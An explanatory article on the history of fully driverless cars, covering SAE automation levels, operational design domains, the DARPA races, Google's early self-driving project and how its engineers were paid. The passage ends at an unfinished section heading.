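# How Silicon Valley came to bet on fully driverless cars, and what kept the money coming

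## What "fully driverless" means and who pays for it

A driverless car is a road vehicle that steers, brakes and reacts to traffic with no person at the controls. From about 2009, Google, the ride-hailing company Uber, the electric carmaker Tesla, several older carmakers and their investors spent tens of billions of dollars trying to build one. Some of the engineering came from races that DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded between 2004 and 2007. As of December 2026, Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, sells rides in cars with nobody in the driver's seat, but only in certain cities and in weather the cars can handle. No company yet sells a car that can drive itself everywhere a person can.

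Engineers call a car that can drive itself only within set limits level 4, and one that can drive itself anywhere level 5. Most companies that set out to run robotaxis (cars that carry paying passengers with no human driver) built for level 4. In public, executives and journalists used "level 5", "full self-driving" and "driverless" almost interchangeably. Elon Musk promised level 5 for Tesla's cars, and the ride-hailing company Lyft named its self-driving division Level 5, but John Krafcik, then head of Waymo, dismissed level 5 as impossible. The difference matters financially because a taxi service in a few cities and a car that can replace any driver on any road are worth very different sums.

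### Six levels and one snowy drive

The numbers come from J3016, a standard written by SAE International, an association of engineers in the aerospace, car and truck industries. The 2021 version, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems*, sorts systems by how they divide driving between person and machine. Driving here means steering, controlling speed, watching the road and responding to what happens, but not choosing where to go or when to leave.

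Suppose a woman has to pick up her brother from an airport thirty miles away, and part of the route is on a freeway. Heavy snow is falling, but a careful driver could still get through.

At level 0, the driver does all the driving. The car may have stability control that corrects a skid, or emergency brakes that act when a truck ahead stops short, but it is still level 0 because these systems intervene only for a moment. A car with old-fashioned cruise control, which holds a speed without reacting to other vehicles, is also level 0.

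A level 1 system takes over either the steering or the speed. The usual example is adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set gap to the car ahead. The driver still steers, watches the road and brakes for anything the system misses, and must also decide whether to use it in snow.

At level 2 the system both steers and controls speed. On a clear freeway this can feel like being a passenger, a source of much public confusion, but the person at the wheel is still the driver. If snow hides the lane lines and the car drifts, she has to notice and correct it, perhaps with no warning. In a 2021 SAE International interview, *SAE revises levels of driving automation*, Barbara Wendling, who chaired the J3016 committee, put Tesla's Autopilot and General Motors' Super Cruise at level 2 for this reason. Levels 1 and 2 are both classed as driver assistance, meaning that a human stays responsible throughout.

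Level 3 lets the driver look away from the road. The system does all the driving in stated conditions, and she has to take over when an alert sounds. If the system can handle a freeway in light snow and the snow thickens, the alert sounds, the car keeps driving for at least several seconds, and then she drives the rest of the way. She may read while the system is driving, but she may not sleep. As Wendling pointed out, nobody can hand a sudden emergency to a person who is reading, so the car has to deal with those before it hands over.

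At level 4 she has no duties. If something fails, or conditions go beyond the system's limits, the system has to bring the car to a safe stop by itself, for instance on the shoulder with the hazard lights flashing. She can sleep, or stay at home and send the car empty if its makers built it for whole trips. But the car will reach the airport in heavy snow only if the engineers designed the system for it. Otherwise it will not set off, or it will pull over when the snow thickens, leaving her brother at the airport.

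A level 5 car can make the trip, because a competent human driver could. SAE International gives a very similar example of level 5, in which an owner sends an empty car to an airport to bring several family members home. Even a level 5 car may pull over and wait for conditions to improve in a white-out, on a flooded road or on glare ice, where a typical driver could not cope either.

### The operational design domain

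Whether the level 4 car reaches the airport depends on its operational design domain, the conditions in which its makers designed the system to work. These can include area, road type, speed, weather, time of day and the presence of lane markings. SAE International gives the example of a vehicle that runs only on one military base, only in daylight and at no more than 25 miles per hour.

In SAE's summary of the levels, levels 4 and 5 differ only in their domain, which is "limited" for level 4 and "unlimited" for level 5. At both levels, the system steers, controls speed, watches and responds to its surroundings, and handles its own failures, with no human standing by.

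So "level 4" alone is a poor guide to how hard a system was to build. The driverless shuttles that have run between airport terminals for decades, on closed tracks behind barriers, qualify as level 4. A level 3 system for open roads in bad weather is much harder to build. A useful description therefore needs both the level and the domain, and a company that announces only the level leaves out most of what an investor would want to know.

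The label also depends on the maker's word. SAE International says no test can establish a system's level, because the level describes what the designers intend the finished product to do. A prototype for a level 4 taxi counts as level 4 even while a safety driver (an employee who takes over when the system fails) sits behind the wheel. The rule is sensible, because otherwise every test car would be level 2, but it also means a company could truthfully claim level 4 status years before its car carried anyone unsupervised.

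Waymo's operations show what a limited domain means in practice. *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation, what does it take* (Božović, 2026) places its cars at level 4. In October 2025, Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* reported that the company's system could handle rain, fog, sandstorms and freezing temperatures, and that it was still working toward snowier weather. A year later, Waymo was preparing to enter Toronto. Snow makes objects hard to detect and interferes with cameras and other sensors, but the experts cited in *Waymo is coming to Toronto. Will its self-driving cars be winter-ready?* (Hughes, 2026) thought the company could overcome this with more time and training data.

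Rain can still stop the service. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reported that Waymo suspended rides across the San Francisco Bay Area during a storm on November 18, 2026, after several of its cars could not get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams. Five days later it stopped again ahead of forecast storms, according to *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (ABC News, 2026). A flooded street would stop a level 5 car too, but Waymo withdrew its whole regional fleet, when a human taxi driver could have kept working on the streets that were still passable.

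Regulators can also shrink a service. The day before the first storm closure, California officials barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways after a series of safety incidents, according to Focal News' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service Across Bay Area as Powerful Storm Floods Streets* (2026). Such a ban cuts the number of trips the company can sell, even though the technology hasn't changed.

A car with no human driver may still need human help. For example, a robotaxi might get stuck behind a double-parked van and have to cross into the oncoming lane to pass. Wendling explained that the system is still level 4 if a worker in a control room sends instructions and the car makes the maneuver itself, but level 3 if the worker steers by remote control. Either way, the operator pays the control-room workers, so a taxi without a driver still has labor costs.

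The domain also helps explain why companies aim for different levels. Level 4 suits a taxi fleet because the company can limit service to the streets with the most riders. A private buyer wants a car that goes wherever she goes, and Wendling doubted that anyone could make a business of selling individuals a car that drives itself only inside a fixed area. A carmaker selling to the public therefore has more reason to talk about level 5.

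### A vocabulary that came late

Google's engineers had been working on driverless cars for about five years before this vocabulary existed. SAE International published the first edition of the standard, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to On-Road Motor Vehicle Automated Driving*, in January 2014, nearly ten years after the first DARPA race. SAE took most of the levels from a scheme that Germany's highway research institute had published in 2013. The German scheme did not include a car that can drive itself everywhere, so SAE added level 5.

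The 2014 edition defined only levels 3 to 5 in detail and did not yet use the term "operational design domain". In September 2016, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2016) gave full definitions of all six levels. SAE revised it again in June 2018 and April 2021.

The committee never managed to make everyday usage consistent. The 2021 edition of J3016 advises against the term "self-driving" because some people use it for a car with no driver and others for a car in which the system does any part of the driving. Suppliers also began to advertise "Level 2-Plus", meaning better than level 2 but short of level 3. Wendling's answer was "There are no in-betweens!" The person in the driver's seat either has to watch the road or does not. But J3016 is a voluntary standard, so SAE could not stop companies from using other terms in their marketing.

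### Three sources of money

Every developer had to pay engineers, equip test cars with sensors and employ safety drivers for years before it sold a ride. The money came mainly from venture capital funds, public shareholders and rich companies spending their own profits. These funders differ in how much progress they need to see and how long they can wait for a return.

A company that pays out of its own profits has the most freedom. If it earns $20 billion a year and spends $1 billion on a car project, its profit falls by only 5%. It has to convince only a handful of executives and directors, who can watch the prototypes improve and keep funding the project without a paying customer. Google's founders also held shares with extra votes, so outside investors could complain about the spending but not stop it. Outsiders also cannot see exactly how much Waymo spends, because Alphabet, Google's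 parent company since 2015, combines it with its other non-Google businesses in a line of its accounts called Other Bets.

A funder like this can wait ten years or more, as long as its main business stays healthy and its leaders stay interested. Carmakers are less able to wait because they earn thinner margins, their sales drop in recessions, and a driverless-car project competes for cash with new models and factories. When a company concludes that an investment is worth less than the value in its books, it has to record the difference as a loss, called an impairment, which is often when outsiders learn that the managers have changed their minds.

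A venture capital fund collects money from pension funds, universities and rich families and buys stakes in young companies. It makes money only when a larger company or stock market investors buy those stakes. Its managers normally aim to repay everyone within about ten years, so those who raised a fund in 2016 would hope to have sold most of its stakes by about 2026.

Its managers expect most of their investments to fail, so they look for companies that could make up for the losses. A fund that puts $10 million into each of ten companies might want to turn its $100 million into $300 million. If seven companies fail and two only return what the fund put in, the tenth has to return $280 million, or 28 times the original stake. A company that might replace the world's taxi drivers could possibly return that much, unlike a modest, safe business, so even a small chance of success can justify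 the investment on paper.

Between the purchase and the sale, the main sign of progress is the valuation, the worth of the whole company implied by the price of a part. If a fund pays $100 million for a tenth of a company, the valuation is $1 billion, even though nobody may have paid that much and the company may have no revenue. The company also has less time than the fund. A start-up that raises $100 million and spends $5 million a month will run out of money in 20 months, and it needs something to show new investors well before then. That can be a smooth demonstration ride or a contract with a carmaker, even if a paid service is still years off.

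Public shareholders, who buy shares on a stock exchange, can sell at any time. They see results every quarter and usually want rising profit or a believable account of where profit will come from. Individually, they may be the least patient funders of all. But every seller needs a buyer, and as long as enough buyers believe the company's account, the share price can stay high for years without the product.

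The higher a company's share price, the less ownership it has to give up to raise money. A company that the market values at $10 billion can raise $1 billion by selling new shares, and the buyers will own one eleventh of it. If the share price halves first, raising the same $1 billion means giving the buyers one sixth. Executives whose plans depend on selling more shares therefore have a strong reason to keep investors optimistic, and a missed deadline can hurt them by lowering the share price, even when the engineering is going well.

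Young companies usually reach the stock market by offering shares after a long review of their accounts. Some driverless-car firms instead merged with a SPAC, a shell company that has already listed its shares and exists only to find and merge with a private firm.

Many projects changed funders. Google funded Waymo from its profits for about a decade before Waymo took money from outside investors in 2020, and Uber funded its driverless cars largely with private investors' money until it went public in 2019. After each change, managers had to convince new people and had a different amount of time to do it.

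## The DARPA races and Google's first cars, 2004 to 2010

Until the early 2000s, governments, universities and carmakers paid for nearly all research on cars that drive themselves. From the 1980s, Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh built a series of computer-driven test vehicles called Navlab, partly with military money. In the same decade the German engineer Ernst Dickmanns got a Mercedes van to drive itself for hundreds of highway miles. According to *Where to?* (Weber, 2014), a later Mercedes from his laboratory covered thousands of miles in traffic, at up to 110 miles per hour, as part of a large European research project called Prometheus. American planners relied more on equipment in the road. General Motors and the electronics company RCA tested cars in the 1950s that followed a steel cable under the surface, and a federal automated highway program tried a similar idea with magnets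 in the 1990s. None of this gave venture capital funds much to invest in. An automated highway was worthless until a government rebuilt the roads, and the political agreement for that never came. Dickmanns's cars needed no special road, but they were research vehicles, unlikely to lead to a product in the time a fund can wait.

By 2002, more than a decade of US military research on driverless ground vehicles had produced "only a few slow and clumsy prototypes", according to Scientific American's *Innovations from a Robot Rally*. Congress still wanted a third of the armed forces' ground combat vehicles to run unmanned by 2015, so DARPA tried a public race with a $1 million prize. Its director, Anthony Tether, first thought of holding it on the Las Vegas Strip but settled for the desert, according to the podcast Search Engine's *Are you a good driver?* (2026).

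A prize can be a cheap way to buy research, because the sponsor pays only the winner and the losers cover their own costs. DARPA's prize also attracted people who would never have bid for a defense contract. The agency had expected perhaps half a dozen teams for the first race but received 106 applications, including some from high school students and some from people who had built fighting robots for fun.

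### Three races

On March 13, 2004, 15 vehicles were due to set off from near Barstow, California, for Primm, Nevada. They had ten hours to cover 142 miles of desert (many accounts give the distance as 150). One crashed into a fence, another backed up when it came to some sagebrush, and some never moved. Sandstorm, a converted Humvee from Carnegie Mellon, went the farthest, covering about seven miles before it took a hairpin turn too fast and got stuck.

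Nobody won the prize. Staging the race cost DARPA about $13 million, less the unclaimed prize, according to Route Fifty's *Robot racers* (2004). Tether said, "It didn't matter to us if anybody completed the course." He wanted more people working on navigation software. DARPA announced a second race the day after the first and later doubled the prize to $2 million, and 195 teams applied.

According to DARPA's report to Congress (DARPA, 2006), its staff visited 118 teams before the second race, invited 43 to a week of trials at a California speedway, and let the best 23 start on October 8, 2005. The course ran for 132 miles through the Nevada desert, with more than 50 sharp turns, several tunnels and a steep, narrow descent beside a sheer drop. Teams learned the exact route only two hours before the start.

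Stanley, a Volkswagen Touareg that a Stanford University team had modified, won in 6 hours and 53 minutes, about 11 minutes ahead of Sandstorm. Four vehicles finished within ten hours. A fifth, a 15-ton truck, finished the next day after spending the night in the desert with its engine running. All but one of the 23 vehicles went farther than the best car of 2004. The event cost DARPA about $7.8 million plus the prize, bringing its spending on the two races to a little over $20 million.

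The third race, the Urban Challenge, took place on November 3, 2007, at a former air force base in Victorville, California. DARPA gave $1 million in advance to each of 11 teams, mostly from universities and large companies. The cars had six hours to drive about 60 miles through a mock city, where they had to obey California's traffic rules, merge, take turns at four-way stops and avoid other moving vehicles. Six of the 11 finalists finished (DARPA, 2014). A Carnegie Mellon team with General Motors as its partner won the $2 million first prize with a Chevrolet Tahoe called Boss, which averaged about 14 miles per hour. Stanford came second and Virginia Tech third.

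The town course was much closer to ordinary driving than the desert had been. In March 2006 DARPA had reported to Congress that an autonomous vehicle able to operate safely in all environments "remains a challenge", and gave urban terrain as an example. Less than two years later six cars could drive around a town, though the town had no residents and the winner moved at about the speed of a bicycle.

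Private money had already begun to arrive. The 2005 rules barred teams from charging their costs to government contracts, so the teams needed sponsors. Stanford's four main sponsors were Volkswagen's research laboratory, the drinks company Red Bull, Android and Mohr Davidow Ventures. Android was a phone software company that Google bought that summer. Mohr Davidow was a venture capital firm whose employees ran the team's publicity and fundraising. David Cheriton, a Stanford professor and one of Google's first investors, was among the individual donors. Sebastian Thrun, who led the Stanford team, and William Whittaker, who led Carnegie Mellon's, both told Scientific American that investors had made them lucrative offers in the days before the race.

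### What changed in the cars

Any of the vehicles in the 2005 race could have finished it with a person at the wheel. Thrun said on Search Engine that a rented car could cross the desert "just fine, provided there's a person inside." His team therefore started with an ordinary off-road car and spent its effort on software.

The software had to identify which ground was safe to drive on. Carnegie Mellon and Stanford both used laser scanners, which sweep a beam across the scene and time its reflections to measure the distance to each point. These measurements form a three-dimensional cloud of points in which a rock stands out from a flat track. Lasers were accurate, but their range was too short for fast driving. Cameras had a longer range, but computers had trouble telling a road from a shadow or scrub in the images.

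Stanley combined its lasers and camera using machine learning, in which a program works out its rules from examples. The lasers found smooth ground close to the car, and the software recorded how that ground looked to the camera. It then searched the rest of the picture for similar ground. If the smooth road seemed to continue into the distance, Stanley sped up. If not, it slowed enough for the lasers alone to keep it safe. Because the examples came from the road it was on, the car could adjust as the color of the dirt changed. The team also recorded people driving and used the recordings to correct the car's mistakes, such as treating shadows as obstacles.

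The laser scanners improved too. A long-range unit cost from $25,000 to more than $100,000, and most robots needed several, exactly aligned. A Jeep from Indianapolis carried 11. When something knocked its sensors out of line in the 2005 trials, it ran over hay bales and caught fire. David Hall, whose company Velodyne made loudspeakers, had entered the same race with a two-man team and a better design. He fixed 64 lasers inside a single housing that spun ten times a second, so they stayed aligned with one another and scanned in every direction. Hall's truck completed only 26 of the race's 132 miles, but most of the successful teams in the Urban Challenge used his sensor, and so did Google.

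Carnegie Mellon relied most heavily on maps. According to Scientific American, 14 people in a trailer studied satellite images and terrain models of the course on the morning of the 2004 race and chose the best speed and direction for each stretch. For 2005 the team collected 1.8 terabytes of images, elevation data and laser scans, including scans from nearly 3,000 miles of driving around the Mojave. DARPA gave the route as a list of 2,935 GPS points, and the team had two hours to turn it into detailed instructions for its two cars.

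Carnegie Mellon still lost to Stanley, but a map is more useful to a car that drives the same streets every day than to one that crosses a desert once. With the curbs, lanes and traffic lights already mapped, the software can focus on whatever has moved. Somebody has to make the map first and keep it up to date, though, which limits the car to the places its owner has mapped. Google's cars would rely on such maps, so their operational design domain had geographic limits from the start.

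### How Google got into cars

Larry Page had been interested in driverless cars since before he co-founded Google. *Larry Page almost skipped web search for automated cars* (Weintraub, 2011) describes a 2009 talk in which Page said they had been one of three subjects he considered for his doctorate at Stanford. His adviser steered him to web search. Page went to the 2005 race in disguise, according to Search Engine, and Thrun was soon working at Google, where he helped create Street View, which photographs the world's streets for Google's maps.

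Street View gave Google cars covered in cameras, a system for covering every street in a city, and computers to store and process the results, which is close to what a driverless car project needs. Google also employed Anthony Levandowski, who had entered a self-driving motorcycle in the desert races. In 2008, with Thrun's encouragement, Levandowski built a self-driving Toyota Prius called the Pribot to fetch a pizza, and it crossed the San Francisco-Oakland Bay Bridge under close supervision. Weber credits this car with helping to convince Google's founders that the technology was nearly ready.

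Thrun took longer to convince. He recalled on Search Engine that Page kept pressing him to build a car that could drive itself on ordinary streets, and he kept saying it was impossible. Eventually he went home and could not think of "a technical reason why not." It troubled him that he was the leading expert on self-driving cars and was saying they could not work.

The project began in January 2009 with Thrun in charge. He recruited Chris Urmson, technical leader of the Carnegie Mellon team that won in 2007, and Mike Montemerlo, who had led the software work on Stanley. *Google robocar breakthrough*, a post on technologist Brad Templeton's blog Brad Ideas, put the team at Thrun, Urmson and 15 other engineers. Google had hired leading people from both rival universities, whom the DARPA-funded races had identified. Several of them later left to start or join competitors.

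### Ten routes of a hundred miles

Page and his co-founder, Sergey Brin, gave the team two goals. The first was to drive 100,000 miles on public roads. X, the Google division that housed the project, later described this as a way to prove that a self-driving car was possible. The second, which engineers called the Larry 1K, was to complete ten 100-mile routes in California without a person having to take over.

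Page wanted the miles to be "interesting", according to VentureBeat's *Google's self-driving cars have driven over 1 million miles*. He chose roads such as the Golden Gate Bridge, San Francisco's Lombard Street with its tight bends, and El Camino Real, a boulevard with more than 200 traffic lights. Other routes went around Los Angeles and Lake Tahoe. Waymo's *In the driver's seat*, a retrospective with footage of the drives, dates the first completed route to December 2009 and the last to mid-2010.

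Page and Brin set the team's goal and controlled its funding, so the team did not have to explain how driving down Lombard Street would lead to revenue. In 2010 Google still did not know how the cars would make money.

The public learned of the project on October 9, 2010, when Thrun announced it on Google's blog and the New York Times published an article by John Markoff, who had ridden in one of the cars. Eric Schmidt, then Google's chief executive, had hinted at it at a conference less than two weeks earlier, saying, "It's a bug that cars were invented before computers." *Would you let Google drive you to work* (Fortune, 2010) recalls its writer laughing with a colleague in the audience at the idea that Google was getting into cars.

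Thrun said the project aimed to prevent accidents, free up people's time and reduce carbon emissions, according to the Associated Press' *Google tests cars that can steer without drivers* (2010). His blog post, reproduced in part by Metasurfing (2010), named the DARPA veterans on the team and said that Google's data centers made the work possible by processing the terrain data the cars recorded. The cars had covered 140,000 miles, and the only accident was when another driver rear-ended one at a traffic light.

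Google's researchers had no plan yet for marketing the system, according to CBS News' *Robot Cars Invade Calif., on Orders From Google*, which drew on the Times article. Robohub's *Google's self-driving cars have racked up 140,000 driverless miles on California roads* (2010) reported that Thrun thought deployment was more than eight years away. Templeton, an enthusiast who expected driverless cars to matter more than search engines, also thought the commercial opportunities were years off. He had the impression that Google was building the cars "simply because enough people there think it is very cool."

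### What a clean run could show

In 2004, the best robot in DARPA's race got stuck seven miles into an empty desert. Six years later, Google's cars could drive 100 miles at a stretch in ordinary traffic. This was a large advance, and it showed that driving Thrun himself had thought impossible could be done, but the test was much weaker evidence that a car could do without a driver.

The main problem with this test is that the team could retry a route until the car succeeded. Suppose a car needs help at random, once every 50 miles on average. It has about a 14% chance of completing a 100-mile route without help, so it will need an average of about 7.4 attempts per route, or 74 for all ten. If the team ends each attempt when the car first needs help, it will drive roughly 3,200 miles in total. A car too unreliable to ride in unsupervised could therefore pass the test in a few weeks. Google's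 cars may have been far better than this, but ten clean runs don't prove it without a count of the failed attempts.

Retrying helps even more because real failures are not random. If a car stops at a confusing junction, engineers can fix its behavior there and send it out again. Google's staff had also driven the roads beforehand to collect map data for the cars, as The Next Web's *Google has self-driving cars… Self-driving cars!* (2010) explained. DARPA's contestants had only two hours to study their 2005 route before the race. Success on ten prepared routes was little evidence that a car could handle an eleventh, so it supported the case for a level 4 car in mapped places but barely supported the case for a level 5 one.

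The 140,000 miles are a better sample, but a trained driver sat behind the wheel for all of them and sometimes took over. On Markoff's ride this happened when a cyclist ran a red light. The engineers checked the sensor records and found that the car had detected the bicycle and would probably have avoided it. A commenter on Templeton's post asked how many times the cars would have crashed "if they had trusted the computer." Templeton agreed that this was the big question. Google had the data to estimate an answer, but the announcement did not include one.

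Even with no interventions, 140,000 miles would have been too few to show that the cars were safe. Templeton suggested aiming for 10 million miles between accidents, which he took to be 10 to 20 times better than human drivers. That implies human drivers have an accident every 500,000 to 1 million miles. At those rates, a driver who crashed twice as often as average would still be more likely than not to drive 140,000 miles without a crash.

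The published figures were also easy to misread. The press reported 1,000 miles without human intervention, which was almost certainly the combined length of the ten routes. Even Templeton, who knew the field well, thought it meant that a car had driven 1,000 miles in a single stretch.

Waymo itself later played down this kind of evidence. When it released its footage of the ten routes, more than a decade after the first drive, it said that demonstration videos are "fun to create" but that the real challenge is delivering thousands and millions of safe rides. Dmitri Dolgov, one of the project's early engineers, told Fortune in 2016 that Google had solved the first 90% of the problem within two years, by about the time the public heard of the project, and had spent most of its time since on the last 10%. In 2016 the engineers were still teaching the cars to get through construction zones,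 read cyclists' hand signals and react to emergency vehicles.

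## Google gives up driver assistance for full autonomy, 2011 to 2015

After the ten routes, Google had cars that could drive a long way with an engineer ready to take over, but it had no plan for selling them. Its engineers disagreed about what the product should be. Chris Urmson wanted to go straight to a driverless car, and argued that adding automation gradually could make cars less safe. Anthony Levandowski wanted to sell kits that would make existing cars drive themselves, according to a Bloomberg article quoted by the technology blogger Gruber (2017).

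Google first tried a feature for highways, which was closer to Levandowski's idea. John Krafcik, who became the project's chief executive in 2015, later said the company had seen it as a quick way to get on the market (Dave, 2017, *Google ditched autopilot driving feature after test user napped behind wheel*, Reuters). Freeways are also easier for software than city streets, because a car mostly has to stay in its lane, hold its speed and not hit the car in front.

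### The commute test

Waymo's *Why we’re aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015) describes how, in the fall of 2012, Google lent Lexus SUVs to employees who did not work on the project. Each volunteer drove to the freeway, merged, settled into a lane and switched on the system, which would be called level 2 today. The volunteers signed forms promising to pay attention 100% of the time and to be ready to take over at any moment, and they knew that a camera was recording them. Matousek's *Google's self-driving car project stopped working on a system similar to Tesla's* reports that Google called the feature AutoPilot and warned the volunteers that anyone filmed breaking the rules would lose access to it.

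The volunteers liked the system. One woman said she now had the energy to exercise and cook dinner after work, and a man who loved driving his sports car was happy to hand over the tedious part of his commute.

They also stopped watching the road. In the worst case Google described in 2015, a man turned around at 65 miles per hour and searched the back seat for his laptop so that he could charge his phone. Two former engineers told the journalist John Markoff about employees who climbed into the back seat or out of an open window while the car was moving, according to *The Handoff Problem (Updated)* (DSHR's Blog, 2026). In 2017 Krafcik showed reporters videos of employees putting on makeup, fiddling with their phones and, in one case, napping at the wheel. He said Google gave up on the feature a couple of days after the nap. Reuters dates the filmed tests to 2013, so the trial probably began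 in late 2012 and ran into the next year.

Engineers call the difficulty of returning control to a driver the handoff problem. A driver who has been doing something else must notice the alert, look up, work out what is happening and act. Waymo cited a Virginia Tech study in which drivers needed five to eight seconds to regain control safely. At 65 miles per hour, a car covers roughly 480 to 760 feet in that time. In a 2015 federal study, some participants took as long as 17 seconds, during which a car at the same speed would travel about three tenths of a mile.

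Better software does not solve this problem, and may make it worse. Krafcik said AutoPilot was so advanced that drivers "became too comfortable, too quickly." A driver who sees the system make a mistake every few minutes stays alert, but if it goes wrong only once a month, she is tempted to look at her phone and gets out of practice. DSHR's Blog describes a hypothetical car that needs help once every 15,000 miles, which for most owners is less than once a year. The owner would then have to take over in a situation too hard for the software, having hardly driven since the last time.

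The commute test was a weak experiment. Google used a small number of its own employees, had no comparison group, and did not publish how many people misbehaved or how often. It also had a commercial interest in the result. Google published its first detailed account in October 2015. Tesla introduced its own highway feature, also called Autopilot, that same month, according to Business Insider's *Waymo CEO John Krafcik explains why systems like Tesla's Autopilot could be*.

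Even a small sample was enough to show that the plan was in trouble. The volunteers had promised to watch the road and knew they were on camera, so ordinary customers would probably be less careful. If drivers fell asleep on one trip in a thousand, a company with 100,000 customers who each commuted twice a day would have 200 sleeping drivers every day. One later study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that drivers who had used adaptive cruise control for a month were more than six times as likely to look at their phones.

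The test did not rule out that someone could make driver assistance safe enough to sell. Google said it had considered features to keep drivers engaged, but it did not describe a trial of any. General Motors later sold Super Cruise, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel as long as they keep their eyes on the road. Mary Cummings, a Duke University professor who studies how people work with automated vehicles, thought such systems still expected too much of drivers, and told Business Insider that people would never intervene reliably enough. Google also chose full autonomy because a car that needs a competent driver on standby is no use to someone who can't drive.

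Urmson's side won. According to Gruber's excerpt, Levandowski sulked and, after one dispute, stayed away from work for months. The decision gave up Google's quickest route to revenue and left the engineers with the harder job of teaching the car to handle city streets, with pedestrians, cyclists and hundreds of other kinds of object, and to deal with its own failures.

### A car without a steering wheel

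In May 2014 Google announced a car designed for this goal, a small electric two-seater with no steering wheel, accelerator or brake pedal. According to Google's *Just press go*, it had buttons to start and stop and a screen that showed the route. The team nicknamed it Firefly, and according to X's *Waymo*, some people thought it looked like a koala. Google planned to build about a hundred, starting with versions that had manual controls for its safety drivers, and hoped to run a small pilot program in California within a couple of years.

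Firefly had no steering wheel, so Google could no longer count on a passenger to take over as a backup. Google made driving without a backup easier by capping the car's speed at 25 miles per hour. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a car at 25 needs about a seventh of the distance it would need at 65. At low speed, a car can usually just stop when its software cannot reliably identify an object. The cap also kept Firefly off freeways, the roads Google's cars had handled first.

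Firefly was therefore a level 4 design with a small operational design domain. Google announced that the cars would "take you where you want to go at the push of a button," and X later described the mission as a car "that could take anyone from A to B." Neither description included a limit, and a reader could easily have taken either as a promise of level 5.

The Associated Press' *Google to build prototype of truly driverless car* (2014) reported that Google wanted to give 100 of the cars to selected members of the public, but that California first had to finish its rules for cars without drivers. The state expected to finish them by the summer of 2015.

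In the fall of 2015, Google gave its first ride on public roads without a test driver, in Austin, Texas. The passenger was Steve Mahan, who is legally blind. In 2012 he had sat in the driver's seat of a Google Prius with a test driver beside him and a police escort, and in 2014 he had ridden around a closed parking lot. In Austin he rode alone in a Firefly from a park to a doctor's office. He had not been alone in a car for 12 years. Waymo's *On the road with self-driving car user number one* (2016) says the car handled four-way stops, a school bus, a pedestrian with a stroller and left turns across oncoming traffic.

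Unlike on the ten routes of 2010, nobody in the car could have corrected a mistake, so Google had to be confident enough in the software to risk Mahan's life and the project's future on it. But this was a single trip on a day and a street that Google chose, and the company did not say how often its cars had needed help on that route before. Afterward the fleet drove another million miles with test drivers on board. Google announced the ride more than a year later, in December 2016, when it presented Waymo as a new company.

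### A bonus tied to the project's value

Google had meanwhile been trying to keep the engineers, some of whom threatened to leave in 2011. It paid its staff partly in its own shares, which gave them little reason to stay on the car project. Even if the project came to be worth $4.5 billion, that would be less than 1% of a parent company worth about $500 billion, and would barely move the share price. An engineer who used the same skills to found a start-up might own a large part of it.

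Google set up the Chauffeur Bonus Plan for its car project, known internally as Project Chauffeur. In a court filing described in Business Insider's *Uber says its former engineer had a good reason to allegedly take*, Uber said Google meant the plan to work like a stock grant at an independent start-up, rising in value with the project.

The fullest public account of how Google paid the project's staff is a February 2017 Bloomberg article, carried by The Independent. Some employees received bonuses and equity in the project on top of their salaries, and Google held these awards in a special entity. After several years, it multiplied the awards by a figure based on periodic valuations of the project, then paid out some or all of the result. One team member had a multiplier of 16 applied to four years of awards. If Google had set aside $100,000 a year for that person, the $400,000 would have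 become $6.4 million.

Bloomberg dates the system to 2010. Uber's filing, as reported in Courthouse News' *Jury Won't Hear 'Motive' for Theft of Waymo Secrets*, says it began after Google bought two of Levandowski's companies in 2011. The later date fits better with four years of awards paid at the end of 2015.

Those purchases also help explain why Levandowski did so well. While working for Google, he owned 510 Systems, which built the self-driving Prius for his pizza delivery. In *The Unknown Start-up That Built Google's First Self-Driving Car*, Harris traces much of Google's car program to that Prius. Google quietly bought 510 Systems and a sister company, Anthony's Robots, for roughly $50 million, so it had already dealt with him as both a founder and an employee.

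The plan differed from start-up shares in two ways that caused trouble later. A start-up's valuation normally comes from an investor who is paying for a stake, but Google both valued the project and paid the bonuses, so a low valuation would save it money. Uber said in a filing that Google had shown a "grudging attitude" toward Levandowski's bonus and that he had reason to fear a low valuation. Google's engineers could also collect their money before the project had a customer, whereas a founder usually has to wait for a sale or a stock market listing to turn shares into cash.

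### Why 10% did not mean $450 million

Most members reportedly had shares of about 0.5% and Levandowski had 10%. The project was reportedly valued at $4.5 billion when the first payments fell due at the end of 2015. A tenth of that is $450 million, but Levandowski received far less. In a list of questions for his testimony in its lawsuit against Uber, Waymo (2017) put the payments, made in late 2015 and mid-2016, at about $120 million, or 2.7% of the valuation. In *Debtor's Complaint for Declaratory Relief, Specific Performance, and Damages*, a 2020 court filing against Uber, Levandowski gave a total of more than $127 million for his work on the project, most of it paid in December 2015 and August 2016.

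Neither Bloomberg's sources nor Levandowski's complaint gave the formula, but their descriptions suggest some explanations. The complaint says he had the highest "initial allocation" of any member. "Initial" may mean that his share could shrink as Google added people to the plan, although only a drop of nearly three quarters would explain the whole difference.

The percentages may instead have applied to something smaller than the full valuation, such as a bonus pool or the increase in value above some starting point. If $120 million was 10% of it, the total was $1.2 billion, and a member with 0.5% would have received $6 million. This would fit Bloomberg's report of some multimillion-dollar payments.

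Alphabet's accounts also make it unlikely that everyone received their full percentage of $4.5 billion at once. Paying Levandowski 10% and 16 colleagues 0.5% each would have cost $810 million. Alphabet (2016) reported that company-wide research and development spending was $697 million higher in the last quarter of 2015 than a year earlier, and that increase included spending on everything else. Alphabet may have recorded part of the cost in other quarters, however, so this is not proof.

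Google may also have paid only part of what the plan could have been worth. Bloomberg's phrase was "some or all", and Levandowski's complaint describes payments "starting at the end of 2015", so more may have been due later. He resigned in January 2016 and may have lost his right to any later payments. Google disputed that he was entitled to the bonus, according to Courthouse News, but it paid the second installment more than six months after he left.

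A smaller base or a partial payment seems more likely than dilution alone. In either case, multiplying a member's percentage by the valuation gives the wrong payout, and the other engineers probably didn't receive $22.5 million each.

### $1.1 billion without revenue

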